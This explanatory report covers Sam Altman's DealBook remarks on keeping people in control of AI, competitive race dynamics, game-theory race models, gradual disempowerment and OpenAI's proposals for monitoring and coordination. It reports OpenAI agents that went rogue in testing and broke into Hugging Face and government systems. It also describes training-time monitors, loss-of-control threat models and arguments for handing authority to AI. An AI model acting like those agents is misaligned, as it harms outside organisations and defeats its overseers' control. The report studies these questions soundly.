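# Sam Altman on competitive pressure and human control of AI

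## What did Altman say at the DealBook Summit about keeping people in control?

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. OpenAI is one of a few frontier companies, which build the most capable AI models. Anthropic and Google are others. On 18 November 2026, Altman appeared with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, at the DealBook Summit, a New York Times conference in New York. Amid questions about share prices and business partners, Altman spoke about whether people will still decide society's future once AI systems are more capable than they are. He said that giving that role to AI would be a "terrible idea".

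Brockman left college in 2010 to join the payments company Stripe, became its chief technology officer, and left in 2015 to co-found OpenAI, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He was OpenAI's chief technology officer before he became its president.

When Altman spoke, Anthropic was due to price its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, later the same day, according to *‘Hard to imagine the AI industry without Jensen’* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in all, according to *Anthropic上市前夕 奥特曼重申OpenAI上市计划 此前曾因安全考量暂缓* (东方财富网, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial site East Money. One day before the summit, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and compared it directly with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The two companies were also courting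 many of the same investors, so the audience would have thought first of Anthropic when the talk turned to rivals.

### The ideas behind the remark

A handover of control happens when decisions about society's future pass from people to AI systems, by accident or by choice. These include decisions about what a society's laws permit, how it uses force and which AI systems it builds next. People might find them much harder to take back than the tasks they ordinarily delegate. A hospital that lets software draw up its staff rota, for example, can go back to doing the job by hand.

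The accidental kind of handover requires no bad intent and perhaps no single moment of decision. A company might let an AI system approve small purchases, then raise the spending limit because the system does it well. Managers check fewer of the approvals because checking is slow and rarely finds a problem. After some years, nobody on the staff can do the work or tell a good decision from a bad one, so the managers still have authority on paper but can no longer use it. If the same process happens across ministries, banks and armies, control passes to AI without anyone having voted for it. In the deliberate kind, people give AI the authority because they expect it to decide better than they would.

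The terms superintelligence and recursive self-improvement help explain why keeping people in control has become a practical question for an AI company. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. A person supervising it can't judge its work in the usual way, by knowing the subject at least as well. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces their more capable successors, with less and less human work. This affects control because the people no longer doing that research would otherwise shape the next system and notice if something had gone wrong with it.

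Alignment, the last of the three, means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its developers and users intend. It is easy to confuse with control, but a poorly aligned system can stay under control if people confine it to narrow tasks and watch it closely, and people could still give a well-aligned one powers that they never get back. This distinction divides those who favour a handover from those who oppose it. Somebody who cares only about good decisions might accept a handover once alignment works, while somebody who thinks people should govern themselves, even if they do it less well, would still refuse.

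### "Terrible idea"

EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) gives the clearest account of this part of the conversation. Altman argued that people should keep setting the course for the future, and that control could pass to AI accidentally or deliberately. He said people in Silicon Valley increasingly discuss or advocate such a transfer.

Some people think a gradual handover will happen, and may dread it, while others think it should happen. Altman's "terrible idea" remark addresses only the second group, because a handover could happen even if it is a terrible idea, and most people who expect one don't expect to be consulted. EconoTimes names nobody who holds either view, so it is hard to judge from the remark how common these views are or how far the supposed handover would go.

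Altman said that he and Brockman agree on the principle but see the risks differently, and don't fully agree on what it would take to keep people in charge. He said they talk through their differences and work toward a shared position. EconoTimes does not record which of them is more worried or which safeguard they disagree about. The two have worked together for more than ten years, run the same company and can see the same internal test results. If they still disagree about safeguards, agreement on the principle does little to determine what the safeguards should be, and rivals who see much less of each other's work are likely to find it harder to agree.

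Altman's remark linking human control to competition has weaker support than the rest. In second-hand retellings of the session, some of them translations, he asks how to prevent an accidental or deliberate handover of control, given the pressure on companies and what other companies may try. EconoTimes' short account mentions both kinds of handover but not the pressure on companies. The gist fits everything else Altman said that day, but the exact wording is too uncertain to rely on.

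Taken as a gist, the question requires any solution to work under competition. A safeguard that works only as long as nobody else hurries would fail that requirement, as would one company's promise to keep people in charge if a second company could gain by dropping the same promise. The question leaves room for other obstacles, and no account of the session has Altman claiming that competition is the only one.

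According to the same second-hand retellings, Brockman said, in general terms, that monitoring AI systems will need new techniques. If he is right, even a company with no rivals could take as long as it liked over each model and still lack a reliable way to tell what the model was doing.

### Anthropic and the "fog of war"

An interviewer asked Altman about Anthropic's safety practices. Altman answered that he did not know, and that he thought Anthropic did not really know what OpenAI was doing either, Katz (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* for the entertainment and media site TheWrap. Altman added, "The race dynamic in the fog of war, I think, is a bad thing," and said the moment called for "more caution, not less caution".

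A race dynamic means that each developer hurries because it expects rivals to hurry. "Fog of war" is a military term for how little commanders know about the enemy's position and strength during a battle. Together, the terms describe companies that act on guesses. OpenAI can see the models Anthropic releases, but not the ones Anthropic is still training or how much testing Anthropic would skip if it fell behind. A company in that position has to guess how fast its rival is moving, and it is commercially prudent to assume the rival is moving fast.

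Altman's answer can also be read less charitably. He declined to vouch for Anthropic's safety when his competitor was hours from pricing its shares, and he had an obvious interest in raising a little doubt. But he also said that Anthropic knew as little about OpenAI as he did about Anthropic, which is a strange thing to volunteer if he wanted to make OpenAI look like the safe choice. In the words Katz quotes, he doesn't accuse Anthropic of being careless.

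If part of the problem is that AI companies know too little about each other, outside inspection could partly remedy it, and OpenAI had already taken some steps. 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on The New York Times, describes a voluntary agreement in which OpenAI and other AI companies committed to assess risks and work with outside evaluators. On Monday of the same week, OpenAI had said it was bringing in independent safety researchers from organisations including METR and Apollo Research, which both test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. But if only OpenAI and its evaluators can read the findings, Anthropic would know no more about OpenAI than before.

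### Safety and staying in business

Altman also acknowledged a conflict inside his own company. Asked why he had thought it unwise to go public, he said that recent months had brought new challenges. According to 东方财富网, he said that a company has to stay commercially viable and competitive while making sure that safety gets priority, and that choosing between the two when they conflict is complicated. In 凤凰网's account, he made a similar point by saying that OpenAI could not please everyone, and that if it simply floored the accelerator, people would beg it not to get them all killed.

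Both accounts are in Chinese, so the English here paraphrases a translation, but the substance is clear enough and fairly candid for a chief executive. Altman described the hard cases as open, whereas a strict rule that "safety gets priority" would settle every conflict in favor of safety. He may have meant only that small gains in safety don't justify every sacrifice, which almost nobody would dispute. Or he may have meant that OpenAI can slow down only so far before it loses the customers and investors that pay for its research, including its safety research. His words as reported allow either reading, but the second makes the pressure he spoke of much more serious.

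The pressure on Altman comes from the company's needs, which a chief executive feels with or without a stake. Personal wealth is probably not the main source. Altman owns no shares in OpenAI, while Brockman's stake is worth at least $30 billion, according to 凤凰网. Brockman recalled on stage that he had told Altman to take some equity at the start, and Altman joked that he should have listened.

The conversation also covered a series of incidents in which OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had got out of control and broken into the systems of several companies and government bodies. One of the companies was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Altman treated the incidents as lessons. OpenAI practises what it calls iterative deployment, which means putting systems into use step by step and learning from what happens. He said contact with reality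 is the only way OpenAI knows to make the technology safe.

This policy has some merit, because laboratory tests miss things and developers have often found out what a model does only when large numbers of people began to use it. But there are two reasons to avoid relying on it too heavily. It is convenient for a company under competitive pressure, which wants to release products anyway. It also does not fit the Hugging Face case well. In its interview with Altman, Axios (2026) described that breach as the work of a swarm of OpenAI agents that went rogue during testing. Developers are supposed to catch such behaviour in testing, before anyone outside has to deal with it, but Hugging Face was affected without having agreed to any deployment.

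Brockman said models had become capable enough that developers now had to think about safety, security and alignment in a way that was quite new to them. He called this a huge cultural shift that went beyond any single company.

Altman had described the balance more firmly two months before. In early September he told Axios that he expected OpenAI's speed to depend, from then on, on how fast its work on alignment and safety advanced. Later that month he said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, as Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported. His phrase "a complicated question" may be a retreat from those statements, but it is thin evidence of a change in policy, because he was answering live on stage and his words were translated into Chinese and then back into English.

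### What Altman had said before

Altman had already said before November that people should stay in charge. On 23 August he told the podcaster David Senra that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future", and that "society and the model will evolve together". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) took him to mean that social choices should steer AI's direction. In the interview he focused on the danger that a handful of companies or individuals might end up controlling AI, leaving everyone else with no say in what it did to their lives.

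TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* reports that Altman was also concerned about AI that acts on its own and might escape human control, and that people took his comments as a reference to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. By early November, Altman was warning of two ways in which AI could go "really wrong", one of which involved losing control of the future. TechRadar's headline, *'We can't get it back'*, describes that loss as irreversible.

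Altman's statements express two fears: that only a few people will control AI, and that nobody will. His phrase "people should control the future" covers both. The remedies can conflict. Limiting the race to fewer companies under tight supervision could calm it, but would concentrate control of AI in the way he worried about in August. Spreading the most capable systems widely would ease that worry, but would also increase the number of developers whose restraint everyone else has to count on. At DealBook, Altman's words about a handover concerned the second fear, and the reports do not show him saying how he would trade one off against the other.

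EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future* (2026), published nine days after the summit, compared Altman's position with those of Amodei and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. All three hold that humans should keep authority over society's future, but they differ on whether people could surrender that authority or become unable to exercise it. A law or company charter can forbid people to give authority away, but it can't do much for people who still hold it and no longer understand what they are approving. On 30 November Altman and Brockman offered a partial answer, proposing that AI companies agree to limit how intelligent superintelligence may become, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

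## Why would competition between companies make human control harder to keep?

Altman and Brockman addressed their 30 November proposal to AI companies as a group. OpenAI could have limited its own models without asking anyone, so appealing to rivals makes sense only if a company loses out by holding back alone. That pressure could lead people to lose control of AI in two different ways.

Competition could weaken human control in two ways. The first is racing, in which a developer skimps on safety work to finish ahead of its rivals, and a system that nobody has checked properly could suddenly do great harm or escape its operators' control. The second is delegation, in which businesses, ministries and armies hand decisions to AI because those that wait for human approval lose ground, until people decide very little that matters. This could happen without an accident, even if every AI system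 did exactly what its owner asked.

### A race between two companies

Suppose two companies are each building a much more capable model, and each can work carefully or hurry. The numbers in this example are invented. Finishing first is worth 100 and finishing second is worth 20, but a disaster leaves both companies with 0. If both hurry or neither does, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one hurries, it finishes first 80% of the time. The chance of disaster is 5% when neither hurries, 15% when one does and 25% when both do.

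A company's payoff is the chance of avoiding disaster multiplied by the average prize. When both are careful, each can expect 0.95 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20) = 57. A company that hurries alone gets 0.85 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20) = 71.4, and its careful rival gets 0.85 × (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 20) = 30.6. When both hurry, each gets 0.75 × 60 = 45.

| This company's payoff | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
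| --- | --- | --- |
| It is careful | 57 | 30.6 |
| It hurries | 71.4 | 45 |

Each company gains 14.4 by hurrying, whatever its rival does, so both hurry. They end up with 45 each instead of the 57 they would have had if neither had hurried, and a disaster becomes five times as likely. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither company has made a mistake, and a new chief executive who valued the outcomes the same way would make the same choice.

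The result depends heavily on valuing a disaster at 0, which makes it no worse for the company than going out of business. Suppose the company counts a disaster as a loss of D. Hurrying raises the risk by ten percentage points in either column, so it adds 0.1 × D to the expected loss and still brings in 14.4. Caution becomes the better choice once D is more than 144, almost one and a half times the value of winning. A company that thinks purely as a business may never count a disaster as that large a loss, because it can't lose more than it owns, but the people who run it might, since they would have to live through the disaster too.

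So the outcome depends on how much a company fears disaster and how much it thinks hurrying adds to the danger. If each company's haste added two percentage points instead of ten, the threshold would rise from 144 to 1,056, and a company with great confidence in its engineers would hurry almost regardless of how bad it thought a disaster would be. Both companies also have to fear disaster for both to stay careful. If one counts a disaster as a loss of 200 and the other counts it as 0, the fearful one stays careful and usually loses, and everyone else still faces a 15% risk. This case is the closest to Altman's reported worry about what other companies may try.

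### The model in "Racing to the Precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which predates OpenAI, presents the best-known model of such a race. In the model, any number of teams can compete, and each chooses how careful to be on a sliding scale.

There are n teams, each with a random capability c between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team picks a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is c − s, because precautions slow a team down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the other teams, where e stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everybody. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

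The larger µ is, the more skill counts compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, which rarely changes the winner if capabilities range from 0 to 10 but could nearly always change it if they range from 0 to 0.1.

Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is the one where no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Say that every team has chosen the same s and one of them trims its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, because the gap between 1 and 1 − e matters only if the AI works. The team therefore gains ε × s × e/µ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins now carry an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. Gain and cost balance at

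s = µ/(en)

as long as µ is less than en. Above that, every team chooses complete safety.

With two teams, µ = 1 and enmity e = 1, each team picks a safety level of s = 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. With five teams, s drops to 0.2 and four in five races end in disaster. Halving the enmity between two teams makes them completely safe. The race also leaves the two hostile teams worse off, since each can expect a payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.5 under complete safety, by the formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021).

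The result depends on what teams know about each other. A team that knows only its own capability takes precautions in proportion to it, so strong teams are careful and weak ones take more risks. When all capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety level at s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. At that level, the runner-up would gain nothing by cutting its own safety to overtake. The winner therefore takes big risks when the race is close and fewer as its lead grows.

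With µ = 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less enmity between teams lowers the risk in all of the model's cases. More teams usually raise it. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Extra teams can then make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks, and they rarely win against many rivals.

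The race is always safest when teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, a result that surprised the authors. But it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. For two fairly friendly teams (e = 0.2) in a race where risk-taking counts for a lot (µ = 0.5), the formulas give a 72% chance of disaster if each team knows only its own capability and 35% if both teams know both capabilities.

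### What rivals know about each other

This finding, that knowledge of rivals makes a race more dangerous, doesn't count against Altman's complaint about a race in the "fog of war". The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* learn about each other's capabilities, whereas the interviewer had asked Altman about Anthropic's safety practices, as Katz reported. The model leaves no uncertainty about safety practices, because at the equilibrium each team can work out how careful its rivals are.

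Not knowing what the rival is doing would make no difference in the two-company example either, because hurrying gives a better result whatever the rival does. It would matter if the risk worked differently. Suppose one careless company is enough to bring the chance of disaster to 25%, and both companies count a disaster as a loss of 100. If the rival is careful, caution now gives a company 52 and hurrying gives it 38. If the rival hurries, caution gives 2 and hurrying gives 20. Each company does best by copying the other, so two companies that would both prefer to be careful could end up racing because neither can see what the other is doing.

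Fear of a disaster won't slow down a company that has already concluded its rival is hurrying. The 25% risk is there whether or not the company hurries too, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect its decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same result in a model where each side fears that the other will get there first. If frontier companies see one another this way, warnings about how terrible a disaster would be won't slow them down much, but evidence that their rivals are being careful might.

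Later work also qualifies the finding about capabilities. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing a risk of disaster. Those firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can't see each other's capabilities. The results probably differ because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once and then find out who won, while firms that can adjust their speed along the way can use information about each other's progress.

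Frontier companies already publish test scores to win customers, which gives away much of the information that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman thought dangerous. The fog Altman described covers their safety work instead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that racing will promote secrecy, so racing may be partly causing that fog.

### Who suffers from a disaster

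All these results depend on who is harmed. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a disaster is equally bad for every team. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead assumes that careful developers pay extra and move more slowly, but that the risk falls only on developers that cut corners. Both kinds of harm are possible in reality. A data breach that brings a lawsuit mostly hurts the company responsible, which gives it a selfish reason to take care. If an AI system escaped everybody's control, careful companies would suffer along with the rest.

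The size of the risk also matters. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a low risk of disaster allows the race to continue forever, while a high risk rules it out. The problem may be a risk in between, which is large enough to matter to the public but too small to deter the competitors.

Some authors deny that racing is in the racers' interest. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. It sets out the prisoner's dilemma but disputes the numbers used in it, arguing that the benefits of winning may be smaller than racers think and that racing makes opponents more likely to race as well. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes a similar case for countries, arguing that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium on superintelligence. Even if both papers are right about what is good for the racers,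 the racers may act differently. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable to them, which would be an example of a high e.

The number of competitors is also hard to reduce. The same work cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those could keep up with OpenAI or Anthropic today, but the mechanism needs only a handful of close rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes another model, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry's resources among more companies leads them to favour speed.

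### Losing control one decision at a time

Delegation to AI could take control away from people even if every company solved its safety problems. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest argument for this in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which examines what happens to economies, cultures and states that no longer need people.

They start by observing that these systems serve human interests fairly well, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people act deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but they think it is more because the systems can't run without people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave even harsh governments a reason to build schools and extend rights. People easily overlook how much this dependence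 matters because nobody has ever lived without it.

If AI takes over the labour and the thinking, workers and citizens have less influence. A strike achieves little when the employer has machines that can do the work. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want.

Economies and cultures also reward some things that are bad for people, and AI could pursue those more effectively. Recommendation algorithms have already made online content more addictive by testing what keeps people watching. Economies, cultures and governments then affect one another. For example, companies that grow rich by replacing workers with AI can spend the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more workers.

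At the end of this process, people can no longer control resources or influence what happens to them. In the milder form that Kulveit and his co-authors describe, people stay comfortable and may be richer than today, but the economy increasingly runs for purposes they did not choose. In the more severe form, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs.

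Competition pushes firms from using AI to depending on it. Suppose two lenders want the same borrowers. One has staff read every application and answers in three days, while the other lets an AI system approve loans within a minute. If the fast lender's loans turn out about as well, the slow one has to drop most of its checks or lose its customers. This can happen even if nobody at either firm believes that AI should run the banking system. Kulveit and colleagues expect that firms that insist on strict human oversight could eventually become uncompetitive.

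They also give several reasons the change might speed up. A company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers pay payroll taxes and minimum wages for people and nothing comparable for AI. Once firms expect AI to do a job, they stop training people for it, so the skills start to disappear before the AI is ready.

States face similar pressure. In a CBS discussion in February, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). An army that waits for an officer's approval before firing could lose to one that doesn't. Both sides might then let weapons decide when to fire, even if both would prefer to leave that decision to people.

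### How convincing is the argument about gradual disempowerment?

People might notice that they are losing control and stop it. Governments have banned profitable things before, including child labour, and a rule that binds every lender in a country keeps careful lenders from losing business there to less careful ones. Kulveit and his co-authors answer that the main tools people would use, politics and public opinion, would be weakening at the same time. This explains why stopping could get harder the longer people wait, but it doesn't show that they would fail if they acted early. National rules also do little about competitors abroad, so the argument about competition seems stronger for armies and exporters than for local banks or hospitals.

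Human ownership is another possible safeguard, since people could still own the companies, collect the profits and vote even if AI did all the work. The authors accept that people might stay rich through shares or state payments, but not that they would stay in control. A shareholder whose AI adviser makes every investment can still sell, but perhaps only the adviser would understand whether selling is wise.

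Kulveit and his co-authors say that aligning individual AI systems is not enough to protect their users' influence, and the example of the two lenders shows why. Each lender's AI may serve that lender perfectly, but the lender wants to avoid losing customers to the other. The argument is not conclusive, because the same systems could also help people negotiate and monitor common rules.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios tend to assume uninterrupted technological progress while human influence declines. That is a strong assumption, because chip factories and data centres depend on stable supply chains, investors and paying customers, all of which might be hard to maintain if workers were losing their incomes. Voters might also turn against AI well before they lost the power to do so. An interruption could be harsh,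 but it would give people another chance to decide.

Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta, doubts that current systems are anywhere near this point, citing their weaknesses in driving and robotics and their failures at routine tasks that children can handle, according to EconoTimes. But firms can delegate decisions about loans, hiring and investment to AI without robots, and they already delegate software work. Claude made more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

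As a prediction, gradual disempowerment depends on many steps happening in sequence, and people could stop it at several of them. The early steps are much easier to accept than the later ones, because firms do copy rivals that cut costs and people do lose skills they don't use.

### Surrendering authority or becoming unable to use it

By late November, the heads of the frontier companies were having a version of this argument in public, starting with the idea that AI will end up in charge whatever anyone wants. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had attacked that idea in an October lecture at Harvard, which OpenAI published on the day of the DealBook Summit as *The Silent Consensus*. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said people in the industry agree that AI will take over because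 they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it would be good. Such a belief can help make itself true, because a company that is sure its rivals will hand decisions to AI has little reason not to do the same.

Altman said a handover would be a "terrible idea", treating it mainly as something people should refuse. Four days later, Meta's Alexandr Wang focused more on whether people would be able to refuse. Wang was writing just after Levent Alpoge, an Anthropic employee, announced that he had used Claude to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous math problem. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, quotes Wang as saying it is "hard to imagine a world where humanity can maintain control" over unconstrained recursive self-improvement. Wang found it equally hard to imagine people controlling a superintelligence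 a thousand times more capable than them in every field. But he also called it lazy thinking to treat superintelligence as inevitable, and urged the industry to leave its default path.

Altman's and Wang's views are closer than this suggests. In September Altman had told the UN Security Council that increasingly autonomous systems could "make decisions that people no longer understand or control", as Castro (2026) recalls in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Wang also said, in words close to Altman's, that people should not be okay with handing society over to AI.

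On 25 November Mills reported for Axios, citing unnamed sources, that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. They think that once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing it control becomes irrational or even unethical. That argument doesn't depend on competition between companies, so if they are right that people will be tempted to hand over control, ending the competition would remove only some of the pressure to do so.

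Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up self-determination. Castro reports that Amodei distinguished governing a society from completing a particular task without help, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, and that he was happy to see AI do much more of the latter. Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they praise human control while building the same products as everyone else.

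His earlier remarks fit this distinction only partly. In a February interview with The New York Times, he said he wanted to hand AI the "life-critical, safety-critical cases", and The Straits Times noted that his reply did not address his earlier statements. Driving a car is life-critical and clearly a task. Deciding which patients get scarce treatment is life-critical too, but it is also close to politics. Mills adds that Amodei has spoken of many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions, so his record doesn't show that he favours handing control to AI in general. Axios stood by its report.

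*Gradual Disempowerment* makes an argument that weakens the distinction between tasks and government. A parliament could keep all its legal powers while AI made loans, hired people, drafted laws and wrote the analysis that members read before they vote. Each of these tasks would have passed Amodei's test when somebody delegated it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, has a similar fear that in five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more.

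This matters soonest in AI research, because a frontier company can speed up by letting its models do more of the research, with fewer people left to check it. By Anthropic's June figure, Claude wrote over 80% of the code that went into the company's codebase, and a November measure showed Anthropic producing new models at twice its historical rate, according to EconoTimes. On 25 November, Amodei accepted that "we may want limits" on recursive self-improvement and said Anthropic did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously. He did not say what the limits should be. Wherever Anthropic set them, a rival with slightly looser limits would move faster, and Anthropic would have the same reason to follow as the slow lender.

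## What coordination and limits has Altman proposed?

At DealBook, Altman called for more caution and shared safety standards but gave hardly any detail about either. A standard needs to establish who must follow it, what counts as a violation, and who checks for violations. Altman and his colleagues have provided some of these details elsewhere since 2023, and their earliest proposal is the most complete.

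### From an inspectorate to shared principles

In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote for OpenAI that superintelligence would probably need its own version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would oversee any project above a set level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how widely they deployed a model. They thought tracking computing power and energy use could make this workable. Companies would first adopt parts of the regime voluntarily, and individual countries could then put it into law.

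They also suggested two ways to control the pace, in a passage that Longterm Wiki reproduces. Major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, or everyone could agree to cap how much frontier capability grows each year. A yearly cap works only if people agree on how to measure capability, and no agreed measure existed in 2023.

OpenAI's later requests were looser. In late 2025, it called on frontier companies to agree on safety principles and share their safety research. It also said the whole field might have to slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement. In *Our principles*, published in April, Altman (2026) wrote that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments, international agencies and rival developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. He gave no test for when such a period would begin, so OpenAI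 could decide that for itself.

### Safeguards during training

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI adopted stricter rules for training, which it described on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

The main measure is constant monitoring. Detectors read a model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

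The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power the work requires, so a company that follows the rule needs about 120 processors for work that an unmonitored rival can do with 100. This small but permanent disadvantage helps explain why OpenAI would want its rivals to have the same rule.

Jakub Pachocki, Sutskever's successor as chief scientist, made a broader argument on 6 September in the essay "An Alien Mind". Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI published it alongside figures on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In mid-August each researcher was running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Agents still needed a person to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed.

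Pachocki thought that progress could continue at this speed into recursive self-improvement and that no one was ready for that. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

In the passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, Pachocki names defence as the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly, because people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents. But he does not accept this as an excuse for recklessness, and writes that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in the stakes. Any developer can use the defence argument to justify moving faster. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, might each want to defend people against the other's models.

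The essay ends with a call for "extreme caution". In lines reproduced in the forum post *Jakub Pachocki, Chief Scientist at OpenAI*, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own where needed, but he believed that "broader interventions are required". According to the summary in AInauten's *An Alien Mind*, he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common until the industry agreed on shared safety bars. He also wanted commitments such as the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, to become legal requirements enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

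Three days later OpenAI published a policy programme along these lines, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). In it, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked Congress for mandatory safety rules and offered to build voluntary standards with other frontier companies in the meantime, "with or without government support".

The federal rules would bind only the handful of well-funded companies that build the most capable systems, not startups or small developers. Lehane wanted developers to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour and show that their safeguards work. Developers would also have to promptly notify, in writing, any organisation whose protected systems a model had broken into during development.

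OpenAI wanted Congress to set standards for the independent assessors who would do the checking. In the meantime, it backed two California bills, one to designate qualified assessors and one to register AI auditors and keep them independent. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had declined to endorse some of the state bills it now supported. That same week, Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to the company's efforts to weaken or defeat audit requirements in Massachusetts and other states, according to Axios.

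Lehane's programme is far more definite than anything Altman said at DealBook, except on when development should stop. Lehane wanted governments to agree on safety standards for deciding when development should slow down or halt, but he gave no example of one. He wrote that if developers couldn't meet a standard without slowing down, they should prioritise meeting it.

That month, Constantin recalls, Altman himself told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt common standards for frontier AI. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that the United States couldn't do anything resembling a pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

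### "People must remain in control of the future"

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman wrote that they believe AI should give people as much power over their own lives as possible and leave them in control of the future. They give this belief as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

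Altman and Brockman consider it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" because of the benefits they already see. They say AI is speeding up scientific discovery, making new businesses possible, helping researchers find treatments for diseases and strengthening national security, including defence against cyberattacks. They also defend competition, arguing that it drives progress, gives people a choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, and they accept that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems.

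Altman had called this same competition a "race dynamic" twelve days earlier. A ceiling fits both views, because companies could still compete under it on price, reliability and usefulness. The joint government project that Altman and Brockman had suggested in 2023 would have eased the race by removing much of the competition.

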